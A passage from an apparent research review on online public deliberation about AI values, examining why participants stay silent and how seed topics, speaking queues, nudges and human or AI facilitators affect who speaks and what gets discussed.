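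People may also leave the talking to experts. Diehl and Stroebe describe an earlier experiment in which members of some brainstorming groups believed that everyone else in their group had brainstormed before. They produced fewer ideas and felt more inhibited than people in groups that had heard nothing about experience. They may have feared judgement, but Diehl and Stroebe point out that they may also have thought the group didn't need their ideas. One software engineer could have the same effect on a table discussing AI values, even if the engineer knows no more about values than anyone else. *Reason Against the Machine* (Shortall, Itten and colleagues, 2021) lists knowledge, gender and social status among the main things that distort power in online deliberation.

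However, the members of the Women's Institute in Randwick started talking about AI straight away. No study cited here compares how much the same people speak about AI and about other topics. The experiments above concern income, unemployment, medical decisions, American elections and climate policy. *Gender Dynamics in Online Deliberation* (Gelauff, Ciesla and Cirone) examines speaking, interrupting and voting among 1,541 participants in Meta's 2023 forum on AI chatbots, but its main question is whether people who were harder to recruit behave differently. Some projects also exclude the people most likely to feel they don't know enough. For example, participants in Anthropic's public constitution project had to have some familiarity with generative AI.

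Some evidence suggests that groups discussing AI leave relevant arguments unsaid. *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions* (2025) reports two experiments in which 4,397 people discussed the use of AI in healthcare, in ten-minute chats of four or five people. In some groups, a bot compared the conversation with a list of arguments collected from experts, and this widened the range of arguments that came up. The other groups were therefore missing relevant arguments, but we don't know whether their members kept these arguments to themselves or never thought of them.

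### What silence does to the result

Silence does the most damage when organisers base the result on what participants say. Inclusive.AI drew the options for its image vote from participants' chats and discussions, and STELA turned comments into rules. If an opinion never came up, nobody could vote for it or write a rule about it, however many people held it. A reader of the transcript might also mistake silence for agreement.

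A Deliberative Poll is less vulnerable to silence because everyone answers the survey, including people who never spoke. But the other participants still don't hear the quiet person's reasons, so they can't consider them. With the Habermas Machine, every member writes an opinion before the system drafts anything.

The people who talk most don't always get their way, though. Kim found that groups moved towards the original opinions of their more advantaged members, such as men or graduates, in 48% to 58% of cases, depending on the definition of "advantaged". That is close to the 50% expected by chance. But talking affects status. In the experiment by Karpowitz and colleagues, members who spoke more got more votes as the group's most influential member.

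### Listening, voting and refusing

Someone who says nothing may still be taking part. They can listen to both sides of the CEO question, change their mind and vote accordingly, which is much of what deliberation is for. If everyone in a group of ten tried to speak as much as possible, they would listen less. Shortall and colleagues cite researchers who want online deliberation to encourage listening and reflection before any decision.

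People can also participate by voting. For every person who writes a statement on Polis, about ten only vote. If an existing statement already expresses someone's opinion, they don't need to write another. But voters can only react to what the writers thought of, so the silent majority has power over which statements succeed but little over what they're about.

Listening helps the listener more than it helps the group. If the purpose is for people to learn from one another, a nurse who only listens leaves everyone else knowing less about nursing than if she had spoken. If it is to give people a say, her silence is a problem only if she had no real chance to speak, for example because the queue never reached her or a colleague interrupted her twice.

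Silence can also be a refusal to take part. Someone who thinks a county shouldn't use AI at all may see no point in discussing which error rate to allow. Shortall and colleagues cite research that links low participation to the belief that deliberation keeps existing power structures in place. *AI Sustainability in Practice Part Two* (2024), a guide for people who run AI projects, warns that dominant groups often steer such discussions to protect their own interests. A person who believes this might reasonably stay silent, and pressing them to speak wouldn't address their objection.

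A transcript doesn't show whether a silent participant refused to speak, felt shy, agreed with the others or had a broken microphone. To find out, organisers would have to ask people privately afterwards whether they had wanted to say something, and what stopped them. Diehl and Stroebe asked their students a version of the first question in 1987, but the studies of AI dialogues described so far don't report asking it.

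## Do seed topics get people talking, and do they steer what is said?

Organisers can give a group a seed, so that nobody has to start the conversation from nothing. Seeds range from a bare topic to an incident a participant remembers from last week. Here is an example of each main kind for the question of how an image generator should depict a CEO.

| Kind of seed | Example |
|---|---|
| Suggested topic | How pictures of CEOs affect the people who see them |
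| Opinion to vote on | "An image generator should show as many female CEOs as male ones." |
| Pair of opposed arguments | "Pictures should match the workforce, or they mislead people." / "Pictures should be evenly split, or children learn that bosses are men." |
| Dilemma | A charity wants ten pictures of CEOs for a report on how few of them are women. Should the generator still make half of them women? |
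| Incident from the participant's own use of AI | "Describe a time when an AI-generated picture of a person surprised or annoyed you." |

A topic leaves participants with the most to do, because someone has to think of an opinion and be the first to post it. If the seed is an opinion, participants can vote on it with one click. When people see opposed arguments, which the Stanford platform shows beside each proposal, they learn that both sides are respectable, but they may also conclude that there are only two. Someone who wants the generator to ask its user, for example, has no side to join. A dilemma makes people choose between things they value, as the ambiguous chatbot conversations in the STELA study did. Organisers write all of these seeds, but when the seed is an incident, each participant supplies the content.

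### Starting from what went wrong

Arzberger, Liscio and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Constructing Alignment*, built workshops around incidents from participants' own use of language models. The 12 participants came from engineering, the social sciences and the humanities, and used the models as research assistants. For two weeks, they kept a diary of moments when a model's response "didn't quite fit the situation". In each entry, they recorded what they had asked for and why, where the response went wrong, what they did about it, and how it turned out.

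The participants then met in four workshops of about three hours each. Everyone described two diary entries to their group, then thought alone about why the incidents had mattered and which values were at stake. The group sorted the answers into clusters, chose one problem to work on, and restated it as a goal. Finally, participants used pictures as metaphors for what they wanted to do about the problem (one compared working with a language model to herding goats, because a few always wander off), and designed controls for doing it.

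The incidents were more specific than anything an organiser would likely invent. One participant asked for publications on anti-slavery movements and got mostly American material. Another, planning mental health research, was annoyed that the model recommended involving people in the middle of a crisis. The groups drew values such as research integrity, human care and sustainability from incidents like these, and one group discussed how to trade reliability against sustainability.

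To avoid priming participants, Arzberger and colleagues didn't give them a list of values. But they defined values and gave some examples, such as thinking critically, so the workshops weren't completely free of suggestion. The diary also asked only about failures, which invites complaints. A few participants had no failures to report.

Everybody else arrived with something to say, which ought to make silence less likely. But the study had no comparison group, and the researchers mainly analysed the diaries and designs, not the transcripts, so we don't know who spoke or how much. Participants often struggled to connect an incident to a value. They were also academics from the researchers' own networks. A diary of AI use wouldn't help people who never use AI.

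### How a seed might break a silence

A seed can show people what a contribution looks like. Someone who reads "I'd like to see more women, but not in every picture" learns that a one-sentence opinion is enough and nobody expects a technical proposal. A seed can also set the tone. If all the seeds read like a policy document, a participant may decide that a joke or a personal story doesn't belong.

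A seed may also make it easier to go first, because the first speaker has something to answer. In the volunteer's dilemma, if a seed cut the burden of speaking first from half of the gain to a quarter, the predicted chance that a group of ten stays silent would fall from 46% to 21% (0.25^(10/9)). This is only an illustration, because nobody has measured how much a seed reduces that burden.

When participants vote on opinions, nobody has to go first because everyone can vote at the same time, but the votes don't show people's reasons.

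### What practitioners recommend

Most advice on writing seeds comes from people who run Polis conversations. They base it on experience and cite no experiments.

A common suggestion is to enter 10 to 15 varied seed statements, though Anthropic's public constitution project used 21. The Computational Democracy Project's *Prompt* recommends a short, open-ended question, such as "What should we start, stop, or continue doing?", and warns that a long description may put people off. Each statement should contain only one idea. If a seed reads "The generator should show equal numbers of men and women, and tell users that it does", a "disagree" could apply to either half. The Computational Democracy Project advises organisers to split such statements in two.

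*Facilitating a Polis Conversation*, a set of notes by an experienced organiser, suggests starting seeds with "I feel" or "I believe". The idea is that people often know how they feel but freeze when asked what society should do. This sounds plausible, but votes on feelings can be hard to interpret. RadicalxChange's *Can AI See Me?* (2026) describes a Polis conversation about AI and traditions in which one participant said they were sad that a friend talked to AI more than to them, and seventeen people agreed. Presumably they didn't all have such a friend, and it isn't obvious what an AI developer should do in response.

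*Facilitating a Polis Conversation* also recommends leaving deliberate gaps in the seeds, because people like to fill them, and those who submit one statement tend to submit more. It also compares seeds to the chalk lines on a sports pitch, and says that organisers who want informal or silly contributions have to seed those too. This is in tension with the advice to leave gaps, because if people assume that a missing tone is unwelcome, they might assume the same about a missing opinion.

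One way to reconcile them is to include every major side but leave out some of the reasons and details. For example, the seeds could include both matching the workforce and an even split without saying which country's workforce to match, and somebody will probably ask. Leaving out one side entirely is riskier, particularly if people on that side already suspect the organisers disagree with them.

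Small and colleagues, who maintain Polis, write that seeds set the tone and give participants a starting point, but that organisers can silence people or bias the results when they seed and moderate.

### Do seeds produce more talk?

No randomised experiment seems to have compared live discussion groups given opening topics with groups given an empty chat. Existing conversations can't easily fill the gap. *It Takes Three to Converse* (2026) analyses 119 Polis conversations, but the organisers had seeded all but one of them.

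The closest experiment found that seeds reduced how much people wrote. For *Bootstrapping Wikis*, Solomon and Wash (2012) offered 96 students a little extra credit for spending at least 20 minutes writing about university courses on a wiki. Each student got a separate wiki, which was either blank or seeded with facts about courses, opinions about them, or just headings and empty pages. Students with a blank wiki wrote 19.7 sentences on average, compared with 10.0 for students with a seeded one. The difference was just short of statistical significance in a simple comparison (p = 0.053), but it was significant when the researchers compared the blank wikis with each kind of seed separately.

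Solomon and Wash had expected the opposite. They suggest that a blank page gives people more freedom and makes their contribution feel more important. Students with a blank wiki also had nothing to read, so they may have spent more of the 20 minutes writing. The participants were students who had agreed to write and had no audience, so the experiment is weak evidence about strangers who are each waiting for someone else to speak.

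Something similar happened on a much larger scale with OpenStreetMap, a map made by volunteers. *Information Seeding and Knowledge Production in Online Communities* studies an accident that gave about 60% of US counties a complete census map to start from and the rest a less complete one. Volunteers contributed significantly less in counties with the more complete map, although seeding benefited densely populated areas and didn't discourage the most committed volunteers. The paper argues that people feel less ownership of a map someone else has filled in. Discussion is different because people can keep replying to an opinion, whereas a road needs drawing only once. But a long list of good seeds might still make people feel they have nothing to add, which would fit the earlier finding that Amazon Mechanical Turk workers commented less when a page was already full of comments.

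*Crafting Policy Discussion Prompts as a Task for Newcomers* (McInnis, Leshed and Cosley, 2018) tested whether newcomers to a discussion could write seed questions for it. The researchers recruited 453 Mechanical Turk workers to discuss whether clients should pay part of the fee for work they reject. Before entering the forum, most of the workers read two comments and had to either write a question for the group about how the comments differed or improve someone else's question. The researchers accepted a question if it identified the shared problem, compared the two views, and genuinely asked something.

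The researchers accepted 38% of the new questions. Step-by-step instructions multiplied the odds of acceptance by 6.7, and people compared the views better when the two comments disagreed. The researchers had picked good questions for people to improve but accepted only about half of the revised versions, so many of the revisions made the questions worse.

However, nobody discussed the questions, because the forum was a simulation containing 20 comments from an earlier study. The experiment therefore shows that newcomers can write usable seeds, but not that those seeds start conversations. Writing a question also made no difference to how well reasoned or relevant the workers' later comments were.

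The best evidence from live groups concerns arguments introduced partway through a discussion. *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions* reports experiments in which groups discussed AI in healthcare and a bot stepped in after two, five and eight minutes. Each time, the bot asked whether participants had considered an argument nobody had made yet. In the first experiment, members of groups with the bot made an average of 16.2 distinct arguments per group, compared with 14.7 in groups without it. In the second, the average was between 16.2 and 17.4 with the bot, depending on how the researchers labelled the bot, and 15.4 without it.

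We don't know whether the bot got quiet people to talk. The paper reports no effect on how evenly people participated, but its measure couldn't have detected one. The measure divides each person's number of comments by the average for their group. Within any group, the results average 1 whether everyone talks equally or one person does all the talking. Comparing the averages for groups with and without the bot will therefore show almost no difference, whatever the bot did. The Gini index would have been a better choice.

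In the second experiment, participants were less likely to say that everyone had an equal opportunity to contribute when the bot took part, although the first experiment found no such effect. Three interruptions may be a lot in a ten-minute conversation, especially when they don't follow from what people are saying.

### Do seeds set the agenda?

The evidence that seeds affect what people say is stronger than the evidence that they get people to say more. Students in Solomon and Wash's wiki study wrote the kind of content they found. Those who saw facts wrote a larger share of facts than those who saw opinions or empty headings, and those who saw only headings added more headings. Students with blank wikis put opinions in 38% of their sentences, compared with 17% for the other students.

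A ready-made list can also stop people from mentioning what matters to them. *Wiki surveys* (Salganik and Levy, 2012) describes an older experiment that asked people what they value in a job. Almost everyone who was given a list of five answers picked one of them, but nearly 60% of those who had to answer in their own words gave an answer that wasn't on the list.

Seeds are less restrictive than a list of survey answers because participants can add to them. Salganik and Levy designed wiki surveys to take advantage of this. On their website, All Our Ideas, people see two ideas at a time and choose the better one. They can also add ideas for later visitors to vote on. An idea's score is the estimated chance, from 0 to 100, that a randomly chosen participant would prefer it to another randomly chosen idea.

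The New York City Mayor's Office used the website to ask how to make the city greener, and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) used it to ask about education priorities.

| | New York City | OECD |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 1,436 | 1,668 |
| Seed ideas | 25 | 60 |
| Participants' ideas that organisers accepted | 244 | 231 |
| Participants' ideas in the top ten | 8 | 7 |

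New York's most popular idea came from a participant, who proposed banning fracking, a way of drilling for oil and gas, in the area that supplies the city's drinking water. An official said the office would have written about protecting the watershed without mentioning fracking. Another popular idea, to plug ships into the electricity grid so that they don't run their engines in port, wasn't among the seeds either, perhaps because freight and energy were separate areas of policy within the office.

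Seeds scored higher on average than participants' ideas. In New York, 2 of the 25 seeds reached the top ten (8%), compared with 8 of the 244 participants' ideas (3%). Participants' ideas still took most of the places in the top tens because there were many more of them, ranging from terrible to excellent. So seeds don't prevent better ideas from coming up and winning, provided that people can add plenty of their own and others get to see them. But participants saw seeds before they added anything, so we can't tell which ideas they would have had without the seeds.

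### Seeds in a dialogue about AI and traditions

The Polis conversation about AI and traditions allows a similar comparison. In July 2026, the RadicalxChange Foundation and three other organisations held an online event alongside the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance. They asked what AI governance would need to do so that everyone there "felt seen by AI". According to RadicalxChange, 39 people heard testimony from faith leaders, then voted on statements and wrote their own, during the event and for 24 hours afterwards.

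Polis sorted 35 of the participants into two groups by how they voted. RadicalxChange named the groups "Boundary Keepers" (13 people), who wanted clear limits on AI, and "Communal Builders" (22 people), who wanted communities to build AI on their own terms. RadicalxChange's *Every statement and vote* lists the percentage of each group that agreed with each of 20 seeds and 61 participant statements, counting passes as votes. The comparison below leaves out two participant statements because they had fewer than five votes from the Boundary Keepers.

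| | Seeds | Participants' statements |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 20 | 59 |
| At least 60% agreement in both groups | 6 (30%) | 17 (29%) |
| At least 70% agreement in both groups | 2 (10%) | 10 (17%) |
| "Disagree" votes as a share of all votes | 14% | 9% |
| Average number of votes per statement | 35 | 26 |

Neither the seeds nor the participants' statements were clearly better at winning support across the groups. The participants' statements did slightly better at the stricter threshold, but with only 20 seeds this could easily be chance. Many percentages are also based on only seven to nine Boundary Keepers, so one vote can change them by more than ten points.

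The statement with the most support across both groups was a seed saying that communities must have a real way to challenge how an AI represents their tradition. It had 91% agreement in one group and 100% in the other. Participants wrote the next five most supported statements, including one that AI-enabled surveillance is a big problem and one that AI writing often becomes formulaic. None of the seeds was about the quality of AI writing, so the seeds didn't confine people to the organisers' subjects.

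The higher rate of disagreement with the seeds doesn't necessarily mean they were bad. Four seeds received two-thirds of the "disagree" votes, including one that it's fine to rely on AI for moral or spiritual guidance and another that the benefits of AI knowing someone personally outweigh the privacy risks. The organisers probably included some of these to give people something to reject. In the 119 conversations in *It Takes Three to Converse*, people also disagreed more often with opening seeds (29.4% of votes) than with participants' statements (17.0%). We can't tell from the votes whether this is because organisers write more provocative statements than participants do, or because participants see a list of agreeable statements and feel they should write another one.

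Seeds may have had more influence on how Polis divided the participants. Everyone sees the seeds, but people who leave early never see the statements added later. *Try Things*, a report on a small Polis trial, reports that early participants never came back to vote on what others had added. In the UN event, each seed got 33 to 36 votes, more than almost any participant's statement, so the seeds had a large influence on who ended up in which group.

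RadicalxChange describes the main split as a disagreement over AI that communities build for themselves. This subject came mostly from the seeds. For example, 86% of Communal Builders but 31% of Boundary Keepers agreed with a seed saying that communities should be able to build or shape AI tuned to their own values. With other seeds, the software might have grouped participants differently, or RadicalxChange might have described the same groups differently. The Boundary Keepers passed more often on many subjects, so part of the division may just reflect how readily people agree.

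This matters because the organisers now plan to support religious communities in building and governing their own AI. Participants did support this idea, and it was also unopposed when 17 of them voted on ten final principles. But they might never have made it a central issue if the organisers hadn't raised it several times.

### Reducing the influence of seeds

Organisers can take their seeds from earlier public discussion. Inclusive.AI got the topics for its video study from a pilot, and the seeds for a Canadian Polis conversation about electoral reform came from reports of town hall meetings, according to mydem0cracy.ca's *Methodology*. The ideas then aren't the organisers' own, but somebody still has to choose among them, and a concern that nobody raised in a pilot of 20 people won't be on the list. The people who talked most in the pilot will also have the most influence on what the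 next group talks about.

Members of the community could write the seed questions themselves. McInnis and colleagues' results suggest that they would need clear instructions and a pair of opposing views to work from. Organisers would also need to remove the many unusable questions, which would give them back some control. Volunteer writers would probably be people who already have strong views.

Showing the seeds in random order stops the first one from getting most of the attention, but it doesn't help a subject that isn't on the list. When participants can add statements, random order also favours the seeds, because they've had longer to collect votes. All Our Ideas deals with this by showing pairs of ideas with fewer votes more often. The probability of seeing a pair is roughly proportional to 1/(n + 1), where n is its number of votes, so a pair with no votes is about ten times as likely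 to appear as one with nine. Polis also gives new statements an early boost, but The Computational Democracy Project says it otherwise favours divisive statements.

Holding the seeds back until a group stalls may be the most promising safeguard. A group that can start without help then sets its own agenda, and the organisers can respond to what it has missed. In *The Empty Chair*, Fulay and Roy (2025) tried this at a 19-person student assembly on campus sustainability, using a tool that transcribed the conversation and simulated the views of people who weren't there. Participants and facilitators said it started new discussions, but some of its contributions were too general.

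If organisers wait for two minutes of silence before showing seed topics, some participants may leave, because that silence feels long to strangers. Waiting also means that only quiet groups see the organisers' topics, so organisers who compare the groups' conclusions should record which groups saw them.

### An experiment to separate more talk from steered talk

An experiment could test both effects if it gave different groups different seeds. Suppose groups of five discuss how an image generator should depict people. A waiting room, like the one in the experiments on AI in healthcare, makes sure that all five are there at the start. The researchers then randomly assign each group to one of four chats:

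1. An empty chat.
2. A chat with a general invitation, such as "Say what you'd want the picture to show, and why."
3. A chat with topics from list A, such as accuracy and which country's statistics to use.
4. A chat with topics from list B, such as the effect on children and what the user wants.

The researchers would measure talk by recording how long each group took to post its first message, how many members wrote anything, and the Gini index of members' word counts. They would measure steering by having people who didn't know which chat a group had seen sort the messages by subject. The seeds got people talking if groups with list A and groups with list B both talked more than groups with an empty chat. They also steered the talk if groups with list A spent more time on list A's subjects than groups with list B did. The groups given a general invitation would show whether organisers can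 get the extra talk without choosing the subjects.

Participants should also write down their main concerns privately before entering the chat. The researchers could then count how many of these concerns the group never discussed. If seeds increased this number, they would be crowding out things people wanted to say, which is worse than just adding a subject. Writing first might make people more talkative in all four kinds of chat, so some groups could write their lists afterwards instead, as a check.

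Such an experiment could be run with about 1,000 people, fewer than took part in either of the experiments on AI in healthcare. That would make about 50 groups of each kind, enough for an 80% chance of detecting the difference if 40% of empty chats and 15% of seeded ones failed to start.

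## What else gets quiet participants to speak?

A seed topic may help someone who doesn't know where to start, but it does little for someone who can't find a chance to voice an opinion or who worries about what the others will think. Organisers have other methods for these problems and may use several in a single discussion.

### Introductions

Stanford's guidelines call for human moderators to begin with brief introductions, and its software platform also begins with them. Saying who you are is an easy first turn because it doesn't require an opinion. This should help shy participants, and it also gives people practice with the speaking button, which should help those confused by the controls.

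Gelauff and colleagues, who built the platform, describe the introductions but don't report testing their effect. The introductions aren't enough for everyone. The platform normally starts with them, but some participants in the 2021 poll that Kim analysed never spoke.

Introductions could make some people quieter if they reveal that someone in the group is a software engineer. Organisers could avoid this by asking for something other than a job, such as the last time each person used a chatbot.

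### Time to prepare

Some people stay quiet because the discussion moves on before they have worked out what they think, which is hard to do while listening to somebody else's opinion. To deal with this, the STELA researchers had everyone rate the example conversations alone first, and the Snohomish assembly had members talk in pairs before they joined a table of eight.

Seo, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Ethics Training Agents*, built preparation into a typed discussion run by a language model. They put 45 science and engineering students into 15 groups of three. Each group also had three AI participants, which the students knew were AI. The students imagined designing a smart contact lens that records memories, and discussed whom it would affect, what could go wrong and what to do about it. Before each stage, they had two minutes to think alone. In the discussion stages, everyone then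 had 90 seconds to post quick ideas in any order before taking turns.

Posting at the same time avoids the delay that roughly halved the number of ideas in Diehl and Stroebe's brainstorming experiment. The students said they liked sharing ideas without pressure, and one thought this was the system's real value. But every group had the same preparation, so we don't know whether it got anyone to say more.

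People can also prepare by discussing the topic with a chatbot first. In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (Song, Yang and colleagues, 2026), 83 people spent about five minutes discussing with a chatbot based on GPT-3.5 whether economic growth helps environmental protection. The chatbot disagreed with everything the person said, agreed with everything, or gave one argument on each side. Participants then discussed the same question by text with another person. About 60% said the chatbot had helped them prepare, for example by giving them background information or making them think harder about their reasons.

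The preparation also affected how they later talked with the human. People who had used the agreeable chatbot expressed agreement in 49% of their relevant exchanges, compared with 39% after the balanced chatbot and 31% after the one that disagreed. Open disagreement was rare in all three groups (11% to 14%). Song and colleagues treated the 502 exchanges as independent, although each person contributed about six, so these differences are less certain than their statistics suggest.

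The experiment can't show whether preparation gets quiet people to speak. Every participant used a chatbot, and it's harder to stay silent in a conversation between two people than in a group of ten. The other person was also a research assistant with a script, who disagreed for about ten minutes and then gradually moved towards a consensus.

### Anonymity

Hiding participants' names should help those who fear being judged or think their opinion is unpopular, but it may also make the discussion less civil.

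In *Effects of Moderation and Opinion Heterogeneity* (Perrault and Zhang, 2019), 510 Singaporeans, identified by numbers instead of names, discussed population policy in writing for three weeks. Each person received 50 Singapore dollars and could earn up to 30 more for taking part actively, with points for replying, reading and getting "likes".

Participation was still very unequal. People wrote an average of 12 posts, but the standard deviation was 36, because a few wrote a great deal and most wrote little. The busiest person wrote about 300. The extra money can't have motivated many people, since the first payment required 1,000 points and the average person earned 590. Anonymity plus a small payment evidently didn't get everyone talking, though participation might have been even less equal with real names, since there was no such group for comparison.

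Anonymity also has a drawback that matters more in a dialogue about values than in a brainstorm. A nurse's view of AI-generated nurses carries weight partly because she is a nurse. If she is anonymous, she has to tell the others that she is a nurse, and they have to believe her. Organisers can avoid this and keep some of the benefit by making only the votes anonymous, as the Stanford platform does when participants vote on whether to move on.

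### Turns and the speaking queue

In an ordinary conversation, people who are comfortable interrupting get more time to speak than people who wait for a pause. The Stanford platform's 45-second turns and visible queue remove the need to interrupt. People can speak again as often as they like, but they have to go to the back of the queue each time.

Participants can skip the queue only by pressing "Interrupt Speaker", which lets them talk for 15 seconds while the speaker's timer pauses. They then have to wait 15 seconds before interrupting again. In practice, people use this to report sound problems or ask for an urgent clarification.

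The developers also considered a weighted queue. They found it slightly more equitable, but people preferred a queue they could understand. That seems reasonable, because someone who sees others jump ahead for no visible reason may suspect that the software is biased. However, an ordinary queue equalises opportunities only among people who press the button, and in the poll that Kim analysed, men still spoke for longer than other participants.

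Fixed turns can also create silence. A reporter for the news site Democracy Technologies watched several rooms at Meta's forum on generative AI in October 2023. Many participants didn't realise they could end their turn early, so after they finished talking, everyone waited for the timer to run out. The reporter noted that a human moderator could have stepped in.

The waiting may add up to a lot of time. In a large set of the platform's English-language discussions, contributions averaged 425 characters, or roughly 30 seconds of speech. The true average is lower, because this figure excludes contributions under 100 characters. If a typical speaker talks for 30 seconds and lets the remaining 15 run out, a third of the discussion is silent. A clearer "I'm finished" button, or a microphone that detects when someone has stopped talking, might add more speaking time than any attempt to encourage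 people.

Turns also make it hard to respond to what someone has said. Suppose someone says that pictures of CEOs should match the workforce, and you want to ask which country's workforce. If five people are ahead of you and each uses a full turn, you wait nearly four minutes, and by then the group may have moved on to children's career ambitions. Students in Seo and colleagues' study had a similar complaint. Their AI facilitator gave them 15 seconds to raise a hand, then called on people in random order. One student said this suited a wide range of ideas but made it difficult to explore any of them in depth, because nobody could intervene during someone else's turn.

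This is a serious drawback if deliberation means weighing reasons. If ten people each speak for four minutes without answering one another, they participate equally but gain little over each recording a video. One solution would be to let the current speaker take a short question before the next person in the queue begins.

### Private nudges

The Stanford platform also sends people messages encouraging them to speak. It does so in three situations:

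- When nobody in the room has spoken for 20 seconds, everyone gets a nudge.
- When one person hasn't spoken for a set time, typically 180 seconds, only that person gets a nudge.
- A supervisor can send a nudge to a particular person at any time.

The message appears on the participant's screen and points out the button for requesting to speak. The software picks one of up to 20 texts in each language at random. Some are general, such as "What are your thoughts on the proposal being discussed?" Others use the person's name and say that they haven't spoken for a while. A third kind quotes the pro or con argument the group has discussed least, according to the software's analysis of the live transcript, and asks the person what they think of it.

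These messages address different causes of silence. Using someone's name makes it harder for them to assume that somebody else will speak. Quoting an argument helps a person who can't think of anything to say. Because the nudges are private, they also avoid the embarrassment of a moderator calling on someone in front of the group. The message to everyone seems the weakest of the three, at least if people realise that everyone else got it too, because each can still wait for someone else to go first.

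Since 2022, the platform's software has randomly skipped some nudges, typically 15%, so that its developers can measure the effect of nudging. For example, two people might both have been silent for three minutes, but only one of them gets a message. Because the choice is random, the people who get nudges should be no more talkative on average than those who don't, so any difference in how often they ask to speak is probably due to the nudge.

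*Estimating Contribution Quality in Online Deliberations Using a Large Language Model* (Gelauff, Dindukurthi and colleagues, 2024) reports the results for nudges to individuals in English-language discussions between July 2022 and March 2024.

| | Nudge sent | Nudge skipped |
|---|---|---|
| Occasions | 27,899 | 5,222 |
| Asked to speak within 30 seconds | 2,929 (10.5%) | 332 (6.4%) |
| Then made a contribution | 2,625 (9.4%) | 301 (5.8%) |

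Nudges increased participants' chance of asking to speak by 65%. This is the strongest evidence for any of the devices in this section, because the experiment was large and randomised, and took place in real deliberations. But the absolute effect is modest. About nine in ten nudges got no response within 30 seconds, and the platform had to send around 24 nudges to get one extra request to speak.

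Some of those requests might have come a minute later anyway. The study looked only at the 30 seconds after each nudge, so it doesn't show whether people who got nudges spoke more over the whole session. It also doesn't separate people who had never spoken from people who were between turns. In a room of ten where everyone takes equal turns of 45 seconds, each person waits more than six minutes to speak again. The software would nudge many people who were already speaking their fair share, and they may be the ones who respond.

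The first nudge a person received worked about 15% of the time. By the fourth, nudging worked no better than skipping the nudge. Gelauff and colleagues conclude that fewer, better-timed nudges would be more effective. This may be right, but most people who reach a fourth nudge ignored the first three, and they might have ignored a single well-timed one too. At Meta's forum, the reporter saw some people keep their cameras off and say nothing despite repeated nudges.

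The published estimates don't cover nudges sent to the whole room, which are the ones that address a group's failure to start talking. So we don't know whether a message to everyone would have helped groups like Inclusive.AI's pilot participants.

From February 2025 to February 2026, a fault stopped the nudges from appearing on participants' screens, although the software recorded them as shown. Six of the platform's eleven large deliberations about AI took place during this time, including the one in November 2025 on AI agents. Anyone who analysed the records without knowing this would conclude that nudges had stopped working. Researchers could treat the fault as an accidental test and compare how many people never spoke in 2024 and in 2025, though the topics and participants also differed.

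### Do nudges produce words without thought?

A participant who gets the message "we would like to hear what you think" may say something just to make the messages stop. To check for this, Gelauff and colleagues had GPT-4 rate contributions from 1 to 5 for giving examples, introducing new ideas, building on what others had said, and raising points that would help the discussion.

Contributions after a nudge scored slightly higher than those after a skipped nudge, by between 0.03 and 0.07 points. When 607 people's contributions after nudges were compared with their own other contributions, the average differences were about 0.02 or less. GPT-4's ratings seem reasonable. On a sample of 30 contributions, GPT-4 came closer than a typical individual human rater to the average of the other human raters, although groups of three humans did better.

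However, the researchers excluded contributions of fewer than 100 characters from the quality analysis because short transcripts are often unreliable, and this also removed the most obvious kind of empty contribution. If a nudge led someone to say "I agree with what everyone said", it would count as a success in the table above but wouldn't affect the quality scores. So the study shows that nudges don't make longer contributions worse, but it doesn't rule out that they sometimes produce filler.

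People who have chosen to stay silent may find a nudge every three minutes irritating. The nudge could include a button such as "I'm happy to listen for now", which would stop the messages and show the organisers why the person is quiet.

### Human and AI facilitators

A facilitator can do most of what these devices do, and can adapt to the situation. A good one ends awkward silences, lets two people answer each other when their exchange is productive, and notices when a participant takes a breath to speak but gets cut off. But people may resent the facilitator, or talk to the facilitator instead of to each other.

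Perrault and Zhang measured some of the drawbacks of heavier moderation in Singapore by randomly assigning people to forums with light or heavy moderation. Light moderators posted the opening message and hid duplicate or offensive posts. Heavy moderators also welcomed each person after their first post, dealt more actively with inappropriate posts, and made a daily map of the best contributions, which took at least two hours a day. Participants in the heavily moderated forums rated each other's arguments as less valid and citizen deliberation as a less legitimate way to make policy. They also rated the process as slightly less fair, but this could have been chance (p < 0.1).

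The effects were small, with moderation explaining about 1% of the differences in people's ratings. The researchers also varied whether a forum's members mostly supported existing policy, mostly opposed it or had mixed opinions, so there were six forums. The number of posts per person was as follows:

| Opinions in the forum | Light moderation | Heavy moderation |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly supported the policy | 7.5 | 6.1 |
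| Mixed | 23.0 | 9.9 |
| Mostly opposed the policy | 12.6 | 14.7 |

People posted more under light moderation overall, but nearly all of the difference came from the mixed forums. There was only one forum of each kind, so a few very active people could have caused the difference. The experiment is a reason to keep facilitation unobtrusive, especially in a country where people may associate a moderator with the government. It doesn't show that inviting quiet people to speak backfires, because the moderators spent their time greeting people and organising posts instead.

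Software may be able to replace some of a facilitator's work. In the Finnish experiment that Gelauff and colleagues cite, the groups on the Stanford platform were the only ones without a human moderator, and their opinions shifted about as much as the other groups' did. But a group's opinions can shift when only half its members are talking, so we can't tell from this result who spoke.

Seo and colleagues' AI facilitator did more than the Stanford software. It called on people to speak, encouraged them when nobody raised a hand, decided who should answer each question, kept time and summarised the ideas so far. Students found the summaries useful for catching up. They also rated their own awareness of ethical issues and ability to reason about consequences substantially higher after the discussion. But the study had no control group, and students who have just spent an hour discussing ethics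 are likely to rate themselves higher whoever ran the discussion.

Students said they felt less pressure to fill silences because the AI participants could continue the discussion without them. This gave them time to think, but it also removed one of the reasons people speak. They addressed 59 of their 74 questions (80%) to the AIs. Choosing at random would have resulted in about 60%, since each student could ask three AIs but only two other students. They explained that questioning a person might seem confrontational. Yet they rated the other students' contributions higher than the AIs', and complained that the AIs agreed with nearly everything.

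So adding AI participants might make a quiet person more willing to type, but reduce how much the people in the group learn from one another. In a dialogue meant to represent a community, that loss outweighs the gain. An AI that only runs the discussion avoids the problem, but we can't tell from the study how well this works, because every group also had AI participants.

### What to invite people to say

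The wording of an invitation probably matters too. "What do you think?" may not help someone who thinks only experts have anything useful to say about AI. *Productive Discussion Moves in Groups Addressing Controversial Issues* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compares what people said in better and worse discussions. Seventeen groups of three Korean students discussed five dilemmas about humanlike household robots, such as whether to restrict a robot's emotional upgrades after someone's mother has become attached to it. Each group had to reach a consensus.

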